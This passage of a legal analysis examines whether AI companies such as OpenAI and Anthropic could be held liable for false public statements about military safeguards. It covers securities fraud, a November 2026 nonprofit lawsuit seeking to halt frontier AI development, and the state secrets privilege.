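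The claim would also have to be specific. Courts usually dismiss a promise to be "responsible" as ordinary sales talk. OpenAI wrote "we think" before saying that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier classified one, and it is hard to prove an opinion false. But it stated as fact that it was not giving the Pentagon models with "guardrails off" and that it supplied models only through the cloud. Those statements would carry more legal risk if untrue.

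OpenAI's deletion of its military ban was probably lawful, because a company is generally free to change a usage policy it has published. A company would run a greater risk if it knowingly signed a contract allowing a use that its website still prohibited.

Investors can sue separately under the main federal rule against securities fraud, but they usually have to show that a company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important and that they lost money as a result. Buyers who sue over a false statement in a prospectus generally don't have to prove intent to deceive. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI.

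If shareholders sued Anthropic over its red lines, the company could answer that a contract worth 0.3% of its revenue was too small to matter to them. The shareholders could reply with the same argument that gives safety staff influence over executives, that the company's reputation for safety was worth much more than the contract. They could add that they would have paid less for their shares had they known a red line was false.

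Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, according to Claims Journal ("OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development", November 2026). The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

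The nonprofits' suit is almost the reverse of one over a false safety claim, because they need the leaders' warnings to be true. Winning would not establish that a company can be liable for misdescribing its military red lines, and might even lead executives to say less about the dangers. The nonprofits also have to show that they lost money or property. California's highest court made this easier in 2023, when it ruled in a case against the insurer Aetna that an organisation could count as a loss the resources it spent responding to a practice that threatened its mission.

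Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for anyone suing over military use. The government can ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, even when the defendant is a private company. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by five men who said that Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, had helped the CIA fly them to countries where they were tortured. The court concluded that continuing the case would risk exposing state secrets. A customer who accused an AI company of helping with secret surveillance could face the same response.

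Claims about a company's own contract would be easier to test than claims about what soldiers did with its model. One example is the disputed document that calls for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", though it does not specify which "national security problem sets" the models were for or which requests they should accept, as The Intercept (2026) noted. A plaintiff would need the signed contract, then enough evidence about the models to show that OpenAI supplied something different from what it had told the public.
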